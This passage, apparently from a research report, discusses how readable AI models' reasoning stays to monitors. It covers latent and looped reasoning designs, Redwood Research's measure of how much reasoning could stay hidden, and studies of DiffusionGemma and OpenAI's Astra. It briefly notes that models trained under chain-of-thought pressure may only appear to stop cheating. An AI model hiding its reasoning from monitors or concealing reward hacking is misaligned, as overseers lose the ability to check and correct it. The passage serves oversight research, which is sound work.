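The practical benefit of the signal is small so far. Carmichael reports that when each monitor flags 20% of cases, a probe catches about one in eight errors that confidence monitoring misses. But the underlying percentages are shares of all errors, not of missed errors, and many of these catches could occur by chance. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, where an error is any token with an above-median loss, the confidence monitor catches about 350 of every 1,000 errors. Of the remaining 650, the probe catches 149 (14.9% of all errors), and random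 flagging would catch 130 (13.0%).

The one-in-eight figure comes from question-answering tasks, for which Carmichael did not calculate the random rate. The probe was also close to chance at detecting fluent false statements.

### Reasoning in internal states

Some researchers want models to reason without writing out each step, because generating many tokens takes time and turning a model's internal numbers into a token may discard useful information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the 8,192 numbers that LLaMA-3.1-70B computes for a token at each layer take up about 131,000 bits. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into tokens. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), such models use less compute than models with a written chain of thought,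 but people find them harder to monitor.

A milder version is the looped transformer, which passes each token through the same group of layers several times before producing any output. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, writes that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing, but does not name the studies. Kahn also reports that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

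Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a design could hide. It counts the longest series of simple operations that a model can perform without producing ordinary text. For a standard transformer, this is roughly

layers × (4 log₂(numbers per token) + log₂(tokens of text) + 17)

For LLaMA-3.1-70B with 131,072 tokens of text, the result is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Looping the whole model twice would double it. A latent reasoning model of the same size that took 1,000 internal steps would reach about 6.9 million. Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found none with a result above 17,000.

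This measure shows how much hidden reasoning is possible, but a model may do less. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and refines it in several passes, has a high depth by this measure because it carries internal numbers from one pass to the next. Yet Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, found it about as monitorable as the matching standard Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. They note that its long answers span many blocks, which it writes in order, as standard models write tokens. In *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, other researchers kept only the most likely token at each position between passes. The model still performed well, and they found only rare cases of hidden reasoning.

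Monitors can also read a model's internal states directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model writes its reasoning down. Redwood Research doubts that reading internal states can fully replace reading written reasoning. It also expects such methods to work less well on larger models, which tests on small models can't confirm or rule out.

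It is also unclear whether Astra's design made it harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture contributing significantly. Comparing two models that differ only in architecture would help settle the question.

### When readability restricts training

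Requiring a model to stay readable leaves a developer with fewer models to choose from, just as requiring it to be interpretable does. The developer loses something only if the requirement rules out a model that would perform better or be cheaper to train or run.

Looped and latent designs are the most likely case. If Kahn's figures are right, a company that rejects looping altogether needs two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that weight-sparse training needs, but it could still decide which company has the cheaper product. Shortening the chain of thought is similar, because each token saved lowers the cost of an answer but may remove something a monitor needs. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well aligned. If it keeps to this,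 it may have to hold back a better model.

Avoiding strong pressure on the chain of thought gives up much less, since a model trained under such pressure may only seem to have stopped cheating. Banning all pressure would also rule out the mild pressure that made OpenAI's agents more capable. Carmichael suggests choosing the most readable of several equally good models, which sacrifices no performance. Follow-up questions don't restrict training either, because they only add computation after the model has answered.

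Outsiders can't tell how large the loss is at the leading companies, because they don't see the designs the companies test and reject. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish how they plan to trade performance against monitorability, and to let independent experts check the evidence. The proposal covers research prototypes as well as released models, so outsiders could compare designs before a company commits to one.
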